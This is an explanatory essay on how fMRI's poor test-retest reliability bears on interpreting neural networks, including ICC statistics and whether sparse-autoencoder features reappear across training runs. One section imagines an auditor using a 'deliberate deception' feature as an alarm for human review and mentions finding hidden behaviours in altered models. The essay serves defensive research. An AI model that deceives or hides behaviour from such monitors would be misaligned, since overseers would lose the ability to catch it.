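# What fMRI's reliability problems imply for interpreting neural networks

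## What brain scans and neural network decompositions measure

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) is a method for inferring brain activity from changes in blood oxygen. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how an artificial neural network produces its outputs, using the numbers it computes along the way. The two are similar enough that leading interpretability researchers have sometimes called their field the neuroscience of artificial networks, as Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues note in *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024). Researchers in both fields reduce many measurements to claims that a particular brain region or internal network feature responds to a particular kind of thing.

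fMRI dates from 1992. In the decades since, neuroimagers have learned that many of their claims did not repeat, or shifted with the way an analyst processed the data, or owed part of their size to selecting and testing on the same data. Researchers who take language models apart now report similar troubles. How much of the older field's experience applies to them depends on what each method measures and where error gets in.

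### The fMRI signal

When a patch of brain tissue becomes more active, it uses more oxygen, and within about two seconds blood flow increases by more than the tissue needs. Koc, Rakowski and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical, Technical, and Analytical Foundations*, put the typical rise in local blood flow at 30–50% and the rise in oxygen consumption at only 10–15%, so the blood in the region ends up carrying more oxygen than before. Haemoglobin that has given up its oxygen distorts the scanner's magnetic field and weakens the recorded signal, so the signal rises when fresh blood flushes it out. This is the blood-oxygen-level-dependent (BOLD) signal. The change is small, usually 0.6–0.8% from baseline, and peaks four to six seconds after the neural activity that causes it.

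fMRI infers neural activity from changes in the blood, and the link between the two is looser than textbooks suggest. In *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex*, Epp, Castrillón and colleagues (2025) measured blood flow and oxygen use directly alongside the standard fMRI signal in 40 people. In about 40% of the places where the signal changed significantly during a task, oxygen use moved in the opposite direction.

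An fMRI scanner divides the brain into small boxes called voxels, each a few millimetres on a side. A voxel's signal is an average over hundreds of thousands of neurons. The scanner takes a series of readings from each voxel over time, and the standard analysis treats each voxel separately.

The raw level of a reading means little, so researchers compare two conditions. In the simplest design a volunteer taps their fingers for 30 seconds, rests for 30 seconds, and repeats. The analyst then fits a regression to each voxel's readings:

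$$Y = X\beta + \epsilon$$

Here $Y$ is the voxel's signal over time, and $X$ holds the response the analyst expects from each condition, adjusted for the slow blood-flow response, plus nuisance terms such as head movement. The fitted weights $\beta$ give the strength of each condition's effect, and $\epsilon$ is the signal left unexplained. The analyst then computes a contrast, $\beta_{\text{task}} - \beta_{\text{control}}$. Subtraction removes whatever the two conditions have in common, so the result depends on the control. For example, a common test of the amygdala, a structure involved in responses to threat, contrasts pictures of emotional faces with pictures of geometric shapes, so it measures the response to faces relative to shapes.

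### Average maps and individual scores

Researchers have used contrasts in two different ways. They first averaged the contrast over a group of volunteers to produce a group-average map of the regions the typical brain engages in a task, as Elliott, Knodt and colleagues recount in *What Is the Test-Retest Reliability of Common Task-Functional MRI Measures?* (2020). Later they used the same tasks but treated each volunteer's own contrast as a score. They reasoned that if the amygdala responds to threatening faces, then people with a stronger response may be more sensitive to threat, and perhaps more prone to anxiety.

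Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, point out that "reliable" means different things to experimenters and to researchers who study individual differences. Experimenters call an effect reliable if it appears in nearly everyone at nearly the same size. Researchers who want to rank people need them to differ, and to fall in the same order when measured again. The similarity between people that makes an effect reliable in the first sense therefore makes it hard to rank people by that effect.

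Suppose twenty people have true amygdala contrasts that average 0.5%, with a standard deviation of 0.05 percentage points between people, and a single scan adds random error with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. The group average is then about twenty standard errors above zero, which makes it a very secure finding. But only a fifth of the variance in the twenty scores comes from lasting differences between the people, so rankings based on two scans a month apart would have little in common.

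Real data show the same split. *Test-retest reliability of task-based and resting-state blood oxygen level dependence* reports that group activation maps had excellent repeatability for every task, while the reliability of single voxels ranged from poor to good. Across 90 experiments, Elliott and colleagues found that individual scores had an average reliability of 0.397, where 1 is perfect.

### Activations, neurons and sparse autoencoders

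A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector of numbers, called activations, for every token. Part of each layer consists of neurons, units that each output one number. The layer multiplies that number by a fixed vector and adds the result to a running total that later layers take as input.

A single neuron in a neural network can respond to several unrelated concepts. The best-known example, in an image model, responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and their leading explanation has been superposition, in which unrelated concepts share neurons because the network has more concepts to represent than neurons. Sharing does little harm as long as the concepts do not interfere with each other. If that is right, an analyst who examines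 a network one neuron at a time will find mixtures of concepts, which have to be separated before they can be interpreted.

Some researchers dispute that explanation. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata attributes much of the original evidence to design faults in an early image network, made worse by weak tools. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons contribute to a language model's output and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons describe a model as sparsely as the learned features meant to replace them. However, in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), inneratom-ai tested 23 open models and found that larger models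 need more neurons per token, with about a twentyfold increase from the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest. The question remains open, and the usual tool for unmixing is still widely used.

That tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that researchers train on the activations of the first, whose own weights they leave untouched. It has two halves. In the notation of Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, the encoder turns an activation vector $h$, with $d$ entries, into a much longer list $z$ with $F$ entries:

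$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}})$$

The function $\sigma$ sets most entries to zero and allows no negative ones. The decoder then rebuilds the original vector from the list:

$$\hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a direction in the space of activations. The rebuilt vector is therefore a weighted sum of a few directions out of a large dictionary, plus a constant. One dictionary entry, with its direction and its activation strength $z_i$, is a feature. Training adjusts the matrices $W$ and the constants $b$ to make this loss small:

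$$\mathcal{L} = \|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \alpha \sum_{i=1}^{F} |z_i|$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises activity, so an entry of $z$ stays active only if it improves the reconstruction enough to outweigh the penalty. The analyst chooses $\alpha$, which sets the relative weight of the two terms. Another version drops the penalty and keeps only the $K$ largest entries of $z$. Gerasimov and colleagues used that version in their main experiment, on the language model GPT-2, with a dictionary of 16,384 features, of which 64 (one in 256) could be active at a time.

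The SAE's training loss doesn't measure whether a feature means anything to a person or whether the model uses it. Researchers hope that meaningful features will emerge as a by-product. Most concepts are absent from most text, so giving a common concept its own dictionary entry should make it easier to describe each activation with only a few entries. The features often do look meaningful, but SAEs that differ only in the random seed that sets their initial weights can learn substantially different dictionaries.

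### Labels, probes, patching and circuits

With 16,384 features to label, researchers use a language model instead of reading them by hand. The model receives passages on which a feature fires strongly and writes a short description, such as "legal disclaimers". To score the description, researchers typically give a model the description and new passages, and ask it which passages will make the feature fire. A good score shows that the description predicts when the feature is active, but it doesn't show what the feature does once active. For example, one neuron that Shone and Dunlap examined pushes the model towards the word "John" both in text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in text about the author of the fourth Gospel, but the automated description of when it fires does not mention John.

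To build a probe, a researcher picks a property in advance, collects examples with and without it, and trains a simple classifier to tell them apart from the network's activations alone. Usually this means finding one direction $w$ such that $w \cdot h$ is high when the property is present, where $h$ is the activation vector. Neuroimagers do much the same when they train a classifier on voxel patterns to tell which picture a volunteer was looking at. A successful probe shows that the property can be read from the activations, but not whether the network uses that information.

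Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information in an activation. The researcher runs the model on two inputs, say "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and "The Colosseum is in the city of", copies one activation from the second run into the first, and measures how far the answer shifts from Paris towards Rome. If the shift is large, the copied activation carries information that the model uses to answer. The replacement can also come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Gerasimov and colleagues deleted chosen features from an SAE's reconstruction of a GPT-2 activation, substituted the result for the real activation, and measured how much worse the model became at predicting the next token.

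With enough such tests, a researcher can try to map a circuit, a subset of components and connections that together carry out some behaviour. Mineault and colleagues describe an early case in an image network. Researchers found neurons that seemed to respond to curves, confirmed this with artificial curves of varying angle and bend, and traced the connections feeding them. They then built a circuit with weights set by hand, and it reproduced the main findings from the trained one. Few circuits in language models have been tested as demandingly. More often, researchers switch off or replace everything outside the proposed circuit and check whether the behaviour survives. The result depends on what they count as "switched off" and how much loss of performance they accept.

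### An auditor and a deception feature

Suppose an auditor must decide whether a language model is safe to deploy. The auditor trains one SAE, with one seed, on activations from one layer, then collects a few hundred passages, some deceptive and some honest, and checks which of the 16,384 features best separates them. One feature stands out, firing on a forged invoice, a character lying to the police, and an answer in which the model conceals a mistake. The labelling model labels it "deliberate deception". The auditor proposes using the feature as an alarm, so that a person checks what the model is doing whenever the feature's activation passes a threshold.

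The proposal has some support. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that single neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also found that neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in altered models.

Still, the auditor is in a similar position to the researcher who moved from average maps to individual scores. An SAE can reconstruct activations well on average, but that describes the dictionary as a whole, and the alarm depends on a single entry in it.

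### Measurement noise and fitting variability

A volunteer's score can change between two scans for several reasons. The scanner adds noise. The volunteer makes movements too small to see but large enough to affect the score, and breathes differently, which alters the carbon dioxide in the blood and therefore blood flow across the whole brain. The brain itself has also changed by the second visit, because the volunteer may be tired or have seen the frightening faces before.

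Almost none of this has a counterpart in a language model. The weights don't change between tests, and the model has no memory of the first test unless someone supplies it. The researcher can read every activation, and the same weights and input give the same activations, apart from numerical error. Computers round their arithmetic, and the rounding can change with how the hardware groups inputs into batches. The differences are usually tiny, but they can decide between two almost equally likely words and so change the rest of a generated text. The Neuron Persona Library's *What Qwen3-8B says it is when one neuron is pushed* reports an extreme case. With single neurons of a small open model forced to abnormal strengths, about a third of the replies changed when only the batch changed, even though the model always chose the most likely next word. This matters for anyone who scores generated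 text after a strong intervention, but much less for an auditor who reads one feature on a fixed passage.

What does vary is the analysis. The dictionary $D$ that an SAE contributes is the output of a fitting procedure:

$$D = \text{fit}(H;\, F, \alpha, s)$$

where $H$ is the sample of activations, $F$ the dictionary size, $\alpha$ the sparsity setting and $s$ the seed. Change any of these and the features may change, although the model has not. Further choices follow the fit, among them the layer, the passages, the labelling model and the threshold for the alarm. An analyst who works with neurons directly avoids the fitted dictionary, since the neurons come with the model, but still has to choose the inputs and write the labels. fMRI has this second kind of variation as well, on top of its measurement noise, because its analysts also choose how to process the data and which regions to test.

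A neuroimager can scan the same person again and learn something about the error in the first scan. If an auditor reruns a saved sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the same passage, a feature will have practically the same value every time. To learn whether a deception feature belongs to the model or to that one fit, the auditor has to train another SAE.

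## Test–retest reliability and why fMRI scored low

A researcher who scans the same people twice can split the variation in their scores into two parts. Some of it comes from lasting differences between the people, and the rest comes from whatever changed between the scans. The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) is the share that comes from the people:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2}$$

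Here $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance between people, and $\sigma_w^2$ is the variance of one person's scores around that person's average. An ICC of 1 means each person gets the same score on every scan, and an ICC of 0 means the first scan doesn't help predict who will score high on the second.

### Two groups on one scanner

Suppose a scanner measures the amygdala contrast of eight volunteers twice, and every reading is 0.05 percentage points too high or too low. The true contrasts of four volunteers differ a lot, and those of the other four are much alike.

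| Group | Volunteer | Scan 1 (%) | Scan 2 (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied | A | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Varied | B | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Varied | C | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Varied | D | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Alike | E | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Alike | F | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Alike | G | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| Alike | H | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.59 |

Researchers can't observe the two variances directly, so they estimate the ICC from the scores. Liu, Hong and Tong (2026), in *Beyond Point Estimates*, give the usual formula:

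$$r = \frac{\text{MSB} - \text{MSW}}{\text{MSB} + (k-1)\,\text{MSW}}$$

$k$ is the number of scans per person, here two. MSW, the mean square within people, is the variance of each volunteer's two scores, averaged over the group. It is 0.005 in both groups because the scanner errors are the same in both. MSB, the mean square between people, is the variance of the volunteers' averages multiplied by $k$. It is 0.133 in the varied group and 0.012 in the group of similar people. The ICC is therefore 0.128/0.138, or 0.93, for the varied group and 0.007/0.017, or 0.41, for the similar group.

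In the varied group, the volunteers rank in the same order on both scans. In the other group, G has the highest score on the first scan but only the third highest on the second. The scanner is just as precise for this group, but the volunteers' scores are so close together that errors of the same size change their order.

Brandmaier, Wenger and colleagues made the same point in *Assessing reliability in neuroimaging research through intra-class effect decomposition (ICED)*, using a simulation of five people measured ten times each. They held the measurement error fixed and varied how much the people differed. The estimated ICC was 0.48 when the variance between people equalled the variance within them, and 0.96 when the standard deviation between people was five times the standard deviation within them. An ICC therefore describes a measure as used on a particular population, and it may not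 carry over to a more uniform one.

### The results for common tasks

By one common convention, an ICC below 0.4 is poor, 0.4 to 0.6 is fair, 0.6 to 0.75 is good and anything higher is excellent. Liu and colleagues instead call values below 0.5 poor and only those above 0.9 excellent. For decisions about a single patient, Elliott and colleagues cite recommended minimums of 0.8 to 0.9.

The meta-analysis by Elliott and colleagues covered 90 experiments from 56 articles, with 1,146 ICCs and 66 tasks. (The abstract gives the number of participants as 1,008, the main text as 1,088.) The average of 0.397 comes from the 77 experiments whose authors reported every ICC they had calculated. More than half of these ICCs were poor, and only a fifth were good or excellent. The other 13 experiments, whose authors reported only ICCs that passed some minimum, had an average of 0.705. Elliott and colleagues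 analysed these separately because leaving out low values inflates the average.

The experiments in the meta-analysis were small (the median across the 77 was 17 people), and some of the scanners and processing methods were outdated. Elliott and colleagues therefore added two newer datasets. The Human Connectome Project, a large public collection of brain scans, had rescanned 45 volunteers after about 140 days, using seven tasks. The Dunedin Study, which has followed about a thousand people born in one New Zealand city in 1972 and 1973, had rescanned 20 of them after about 79 days, using four tasks. For each task, the researchers chose in advance the brain region it was designed to activate.

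All eleven tasks activated their target regions in the group average. The ICCs for individual scores in those regions ranged from 0.067 to 0.485, with a language task scoring highest. The mean was 0.251 in the Connectome data and 0.309 in the Dunedin data. Scores in a task's target regions were not significantly more reliable than scores in regions that other tasks were meant to activate, which is a problem for researchers who chose a task because it activates a particular region.

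Structural scans of the same people, which record the brain's anatomy rather than its activity, were much more reliable. Average cortical thickness had an ICC of about 0.95, and total surface area had an ICC above 0.99. MRI can clearly distinguish between these people, so the problem is with the task scores.

Larger samples did not raise reliability. *Reliability and Stability Challenges in ABCD Task fMRI Data* (Kennedy, Harms and colleagues, 2021) analysed scans of several thousand American children, who were first scanned at the age of nine or ten. In the regions that the tasks were known to engage, the average ICC was 0.078 between two runs in the same visit and 0.054 between visits two years apart. Short runs, of about five minutes each, and head movement partly explain these low values. The quarter of the children who moved least had ICCs three times as high as the quarter who moved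 most, though still poor. Growing up could also have changed how the children ranked against one another over two years, but it can't explain the low agreement within a single visit.

A single small study gives only a rough estimate of reliability. With 20 people, two scans each and an estimated ICC of 0.4, Liu and colleagues' formula gives a 95% confidence interval of about −0.03 to 0.71, so the measure could be anywhere from worthless to good. For this reason, Elliott and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions about any one task. Their pooled average has a much narrower interval, from 0.330 to 0.460.

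Neuroimagers have been slow to take this uncertainty into account. Liu and colleagues reviewed papers that reported original ICCs in the journal *NeuroImage* between 2022 and 2024. Eleven gave enough detail to check, and the reviewers recalculated 283 of their conclusions, such as that a measure had "good" reliability or that one method was more reliable than another. Only 123 (43%) were still supported. The low scores of 2020 rest on a large pool of data, unlike many of the individual claims of high or improved reliability since then.

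### Connections between regions

Researchers also use fMRI to measure functional connectivity, which is how closely the signals of two regions rise and fall together over time. They usually do this while the volunteer lies in the scanner without a task. Each pair of regions gives one number, called an edge. Functional connectivity doesn't rely on a contrast between conditions, so it might have avoided the problems of task scores.

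fMRI was no more reliable at measuring individual edges, the functional connections between pairs of brain regions. *A decade of test-retest reliability of functional connectivity* (Noble, Scheinost and Constable, 2019) pooled 25 studies and found an average ICC of 0.29 for a single edge (confidence interval 0.23 to 0.36). Edges were more reliable when they were strong, when they joined regions of the same network, and when researchers had collected more data per person. Reliability also tended to be higher when researchers had not corrected for artefacts such as head motion, probably because some artefacts are themselves repeatable.

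The split between group averages and individual scores appears here too. In *The YOUth cohort study*, the average connectivity pattern of the whole group correlated at 0.95 between the first and second scans. The individual edges had a mean ICC of 0.36, with values from −0.41 to 0.85. (The estimate is negative whenever MSW is larger than MSB, which often happens by chance when the true ICC is close to zero.)

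### The dispute over what to measure

Elliott and colleagues had tested the average response of a region. In *fMRI can be highly reliable, but it depends on what you measure*, Kragel, Han and colleagues (2021) argued that small samples, the choice of tasks and this dated measure had made fMRI look less reliable than it is. They favoured multivariate measures, which combine the signals of many voxels, typically with weights fitted by machine learning to predict something, such as how much pain a person feels. In eight studies of pain and one large study of emotional images, such measures had short-term ICCs above 0.75.

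The best evidence concerns an fMRI pattern called the Neurologic Pain Signature. *Effect sizes and test-retest reliability of the fMRI-based neurologic pain signature* reports an ICC of 0.84 across 295 people in eight studies. This is a strong result, but the retests took place on the same day, which left less time for change than the months between the Connectome and Dunedin scans. There were also about 70 trials per person on average, and the researchers found that excellent reliability required at least 60. The signature was still much better at tracking changes in one person's pain than at predicting which people would report more of it.

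Kragel and colleagues also argued that some uses of fMRI don't require ranking people. A doctor might only want to know whether a mental state is present, and for that the signal has to differ between states in the same way each time. They called this task reliability. When they reanalysed the Connectome data that Elliott and colleagues had used, they found that task reliability was excellent over about four months.

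Elliott and colleagues agreed that no single number could cover every use of task fMRI, and their original paper had recommended multivariate measures. But they disputed that region averages were outdated. About half of the reliability estimates in their meta-analysis had appeared in the previous five years, and large new projects were still using similar tasks. They also objected that some of the examples concerned effects within people. A scan may always show whether someone is viewing faces or shapes and still be useless for distinguishing one person from another.

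Kragel and colleagues described COVID-19 tests as a medical marker that does not need high test–retest reliability. Elliott and colleagues replied that an infected person who takes the test twice within an hour should get the same result both times. The retest has to come before the thing being measured has had time to change.

The evidence suggests that a region's average response ranks people poorly over months, while some trained patterns rank them well over a day. Neither result settles the question the other addresses. The auditor's deception alarm has to separate passages within a single model, which is closer to task reliability than to ranking people. Low ICCs for individual brains are therefore not direct evidence against the alarm. Evidence against it would have to show that the feature separates the passages differently when researchers repeat the procedure that produced the feature.

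### Why strong effects can rank people poorly

The tasks in these studies were not badly made, but most come from experiments that measure average brain activity across a group, in which it helps if people respond alike.

Hedge and colleagues named the resulting conflict the reliability paradox and measured it outside the scanner by giving people seven classic psychological tasks on two occasions. One was the Stroop task, in which people name the colour of a word's ink and slow down if the word spells a different colour. The slowing is easy to demonstrate even in small samples, as *Reliability and statistical power* notes. Yet the reliabilities of individual scores on the seven tasks ranged from 0 to 0.82, and most were surprisingly low for such widely used tasks. This was mainly because people differed little from each other, not because the measurements were especially noisy.

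Both groups in the table of eight volunteers have an average contrast of 0.50% on the first scan. That average is about 4 standard errors above zero in the varied group and almost 14 in the group of similar people, so an experimenter would much prefer the result from the similar group.

This preference may have shaped the set of tasks that researchers use. *Test-retest reliability for common tasks in vision science* describes it as a selection pressure. Tasks become popular if they give a significant result nearly every time, which is more likely when people respond alike. Decades later, researchers looking for a well-established task for comparing individuals choose from a set that has already lost many of the tasks on which individuals differ.

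Subtracting one response from another lowers reliability further. Suppose the amygdala's responses to faces and to shapes each have a reliability of 0.94, and the two correlate at 0.90 across people because some people's amygdalas respond strongly to any picture. If each response has a variance of 1, the difference between them has a variance of $1 + 1 - 2(0.90) = 0.20$. Each response has an error variance of 0.06, and these add up to 0.12 in the difference. Only 0.08 of the 0.20 reflects lasting differences between people, so the faces-minus-shapes contrast has a reliability of 0.40. Both responses have excellent reliability, but the contrast has barely adequate reliability because subtraction removed most of the lasting differences between people and none of the noise.

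This problem has no complete fix, because the contrast isolates the response to faces from the response to pictures in general. But task designers can look for versions of a task on which people differ more. In *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks*, researchers changed several Stroop-like tasks so that people had to process the conflicting information more fully. Two of the new versions gave reliable individual scores in fewer than 100 trials.

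### What unreliable scores cost

Researchers usually rank people by a brain score to learn whether the score correlates with something else, such as anxiety. Unreliable scores make any such correlation look weaker than it is.

Let each observed score be a true score plus random error. If the errors in the brain measure have nothing to do with the errors in the anxiety measure, they leave the covariance between the two unchanged. But they widen the spread of both sets of scores, and a correlation is the covariance divided by the two spreads. A reliability of 0.4 means that the true variance is 0.4 of the observed variance, so the true standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.4}$ of the observed one. The observed correlation therefore shrinks by the square root of each reliability:

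$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\text{rel}_A \times \text{rel}_B}$$

If the true correlation between a brain measure and a questionnaire score is 0.5, and their reliabilities are 0.4 and 0.8, the expected observed correlation is $0.5 \times \sqrt{0.4 \times 0.8}$, or about 0.28. Psychologists call this reduction attenuation.

Weaker correlations take more people to detect. A study needs about 29 people for an 80% chance of finding a correlation of 0.5 at the usual 5% significance level, and almost 100 for a correlation of 0.28. The required sample is roughly inversely proportional to the product of the two measures' reliabilities.

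Elliott and colleagues calculated the sample sizes needed for more typical effects, generously assuming that the behavioural measure is perfectly reliable. At their average ICC of 0.397, detecting a true correlation of 0.3 requires more than 214 people and detecting one of 0.1 requires around 2,000, whereas the median fMRI study had 28.5.

Marek, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals*, reached a similar figure from data. They looked for links between brain measures and behaviour that would repeat in new samples. Alzforum's *Like GWAS, BWAS Need Thousands of Participants* reports that they used three large collections of scans, including cognitive data from 35,735 healthy adults. Most studies of this kind have fewer than 100 participants because scanning is expensive.

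Low reliability only partly explains why these studies need so many people. Even if brain and behaviour were both measured perfectly, detecting a correlation of 0.1 would take nearly 800 people. If the fMRI measure has an ICC of 0.4, it takes two and a half times as many. If most true links between brain and behaviour are this weak, better scanning would have given the small studies a better chance of detecting them, but the studies would still have been too small.

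Attenuation also affects comparisons between groups, such as patients and healthy volunteers. *Clarifying the reliability paradox* (2025) quotes several papers that say researchers can avoid attenuation by comparing groups instead of correlating scores, and argues that they are mistaken. Researchers judge the difference between group averages against the spread of scores within each group, and random error widens that spread without changing the difference. For example, if patients truly differ from healthy volunteers by 0.8 standard deviations, which is a large effect, and the scores within each group have a reliability of 0.4, the difference will look like 0.8 × √0.4, or about 0.5 standard deviations.

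### Longer and repeated scanning

If random error is the problem, a researcher can reduce it by scanning each person more often and averaging. The lasting differences between people stay the same in the average, while the error variance falls in proportion to the number of sessions, $m$. Putting $\sigma_w^2/m$ in place of $\sigma_w^2$ in the definition of the ICC gives the Spearman–Brown formula:

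$$\text{ICC}_m = \frac{m \times \text{ICC}}{1 + (m-1) \times \text{ICC}}$$

With an ICC of 0.4 for one session, the average of four sessions has an ICC of 1.6/2.2, or about 0.73. Each further session adds less, so it takes six sessions to reach 0.8 and fourteen to reach 0.9, the level some recommend for decisions about a single patient.

Reliability also depends on how the researcher spreads the scans across days. Brandmaier and colleagues divide the error into parts, such as the part that changes from day to day and the part that changes from scan to scan. Suppose that lasting differences make up 0.4 of the variance in a single scan, day-to-day changes 0.3, and scan-to-scan noise the other 0.3. Averaging four scans from four different days reduces both kinds of error and gives a reliability of 0.73, as before. Averaging four scans from the same day reduces only the scan-to-scan noise, because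 a volunteer who slept badly is tired in all four. The reliability is then 0.4/(0.4 + 0.3 + 0.075), or about 0.52.

Behavioural data are consistent with this. *A measure of reliability convergence to select and optimize cognitive tasks* tested more than 250 people on a set of tasks over several days. It found that reliability rose with the number of trials, but concluded that stable, trait-like scores may require more than one session.

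Some laboratories have scanned a few people for many sessions each, an approach known as precision mapping or dense sampling. Elliott and colleagues cite this work as showing that more data per person makes functional connectivity measures more reliable, but they describe the evidence for tasks as preliminary. The reliability of the pain signature also rose with the number of trials. However, more time in the scanner is hard on children and patients, who tend to move more as a scan goes on, so the extra data can be of lower quality.

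Statistical modelling is a cheaper way to deal with noisy trials. A standard analysis averages all of a person's trials and discards the information about how much they varied. A hierarchical model keeps every trial and estimates the variation between trials separately from the variation between people. *Complementary benefits of multivariate and hierarchical models* applied this method to data from people who had done a Stroop task in the scanner twice, several months apart. In many regions at the front and sides of the brain, the estimated reliability was close to the maximum. This suggests that lasting differences between people exist and that noisy trials had hidden them. It doesn't mean that a clinic could measure a patient that well in one visit, because the estimate excludes the noise between trials and so is close to what a researcher would get with an unlimited number of them.

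More sessions also help researchers measure reliability itself. Liu and colleagues calculate that distinguishing an ICC of 0.8 from one of 0.6 in separate groups requires 96 people per group with two sessions each, 64 with three and 54 with four.

All of these gains depend on errors being independent between sessions. Rerunning a saved sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't meet that condition, because any error from its training recurs in every run. To average that error out, an auditor would have to train several SAEs with different seeds and then match the features of each to those of the others. Neuroimagers never had to do this matching, because they know that a volunteer who returns for a second scan is the same person.

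## Whether sparse autoencoders find the same features twice

Training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) a second time is the closest equivalent to repeating an fMRI scan. The researcher keeps the language model, text and settings the same, changes the random seed, trains a new SAE and looks for each of the old features in the new dictionary. The number found depends partly on the criterion for counting two features as the same.

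### How to match two dictionaries

The order of the features in a dictionary is arbitrary. Feature 500 of one SAE has no connection with feature 500 of another, so researchers pair features by comparing their directions. The usual measure is cosine similarity. For two directions $u$ and $v$ it is

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

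Most researchers count two features as a match if their cosine similarity is at least 0.7, which allows an angle of up to about 46 degrees. Such a match is almost never due to chance, because almost any two directions in a space with many dimensions are close to perpendicular. GPT-2's activations, for example, have 768 entries. If a dictionary held 16,384 random directions in that space, the one closest to a given feature would typically have a cosine of only about 0.14. Matched features can still be some way from identical, since at a cosine of 0.7 only about half (0.7²) of the squared length of one direction lies along the other.

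Researchers also need a rule for pairing features. The simplest is best match, which pairs each feature with its closest counterpart in the other dictionary, even if that counterpart is already paired. The alternative is one-to-one matching, which uses the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. Suppose feature A1 has a cosine similarity of 0.90 with B1 and 0.30 with B2, and A2 has 0.75 with B1 and 0.20 with B2. Best match pairs both A1 and A2 with B1, and both count as found. One-to-one matching pairs A1 with B1 and A2 with B2, so only A1 counts as found, because A2 and B2 have a similarity of just 0.20.

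Real dictionaries seldom produce such conflicts. When Gerasimov and colleagues tried both rules, the two sets of matched features had a Jaccard overlap (shared members divided by all members) of 0.978. Best match also takes far less time and memory. The research group EleutherAI reported in a blog post that the Hungarian algorithm took eight hours and more than 300 gigabytes of memory for dictionaries of 131,000 features.

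*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) uses a stricter test. Each feature has an encoder direction, which determines when it fires, and a decoder direction, which it adds to the reconstruction. Paulo and Belrose matched the features with the Hungarian algorithm twice, once using encoder directions and once using decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared only if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in both. They chose 0.7 because it excludes over 99% of the features whose two pairings disagree.

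In most of these experiments, both SAEs are trained on the same text in the same order, so only the starting weights differ. This makes the cause of any difference clear, but it leaves out the variation that new text would add, much as two scans on one day leave out day-to-day changes. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) notes that a shared order probably makes features easier to match. For an auditor who would collect fresh text for each run, published match rates are more likely to be too high than too low.

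### Why a match rate is not an ICC

A match rate of 30% can't be compared with the average intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.397 for task fMRI, and no formula converts one into the other. The similar values therefore aren't evidence that the two fields have much the same problem. An ICC depends on how much the people in the study differ. A match rate is the share of features that pass a cutoff, so it falls if the researcher raises the cutoff from 0.7 to 0.9, even though the SAEs haven't changed.

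Even two measures of SAE repeatability can differ in this way. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers should prioritize consistent features, and report a score of 0.80 for SAEs that keep only the $K$ largest activations (TopK SAEs). This score isn't directly comparable with the 30%, because it is the average cosine over all one-to-one pairs, a measure taken from research on independent component analysis. An average of 0.8 could mean that every pair has a cosine of 0.8, in which case all the features pass the 0.7 cutoff, or that half the pairs have a cosine of 1.0 and half 0.6, in which case only half pass.

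### How many features come back

Paulo and Belrose first trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on Pythia-160M, a small open model. By their strict rule, the SAEs shared 42% of their features. EleutherAI's post gave 53% for a pair of the same size on the same layer, so these figures can vary. On Llama 3 8B, a much larger model, SAEs with 131,000 features each shared 30%.

Training more SAEs reduced the share of unmatched features only slowly. With nine SAEs on the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in any one of them still had no match in the other eight. The best-fitting curve for the decline levelled off above zero, which suggests that some features would stay unmatched however many SAEs the researchers trained.

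Larger dictionaries shared a smaller proportion of their features between training runs, as did SAEs that allowed more features to be active at once. Longer training raised the proportion. The effect of size is a problem because researchers use large dictionaries to capture rare concepts.

Many of the unmatched features looked interpretable. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity with a score of 0.865 out of 1. The feature it was paired with in the other SAE had a similarity of 0.10 and fired on characters inside longer words, often in languages other than English. Features that appeared in more of the SAEs had better descriptions on average, but a good description doesn't show that a feature will appear in another SAE.

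Gerasimov and colleagues asked how likely each single feature is to return. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, took one as the anchor, and counted how many of the other 95 contained a match for each of its 16,384 features. If feature $i$ had a match in $X_i$ of them, its estimated probability of reappearing is

$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{X_i}{95}$$

The mean probability was about 0.75, but most features had probabilities near 0 or 1. In this setting, about 52% of features were stable, which Gerasimov and colleagues define as a probability of at least 0.95, and about 10% were unstable, with a probability of at most 0.05. The remaining 38% were in between.

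These results are better than those of Paulo and Belrose, but Gerasimov and colleagues used a smaller dictionary and a different model. They also compared only decoder directions, so a feature whose encoder direction had changed could still count as found.

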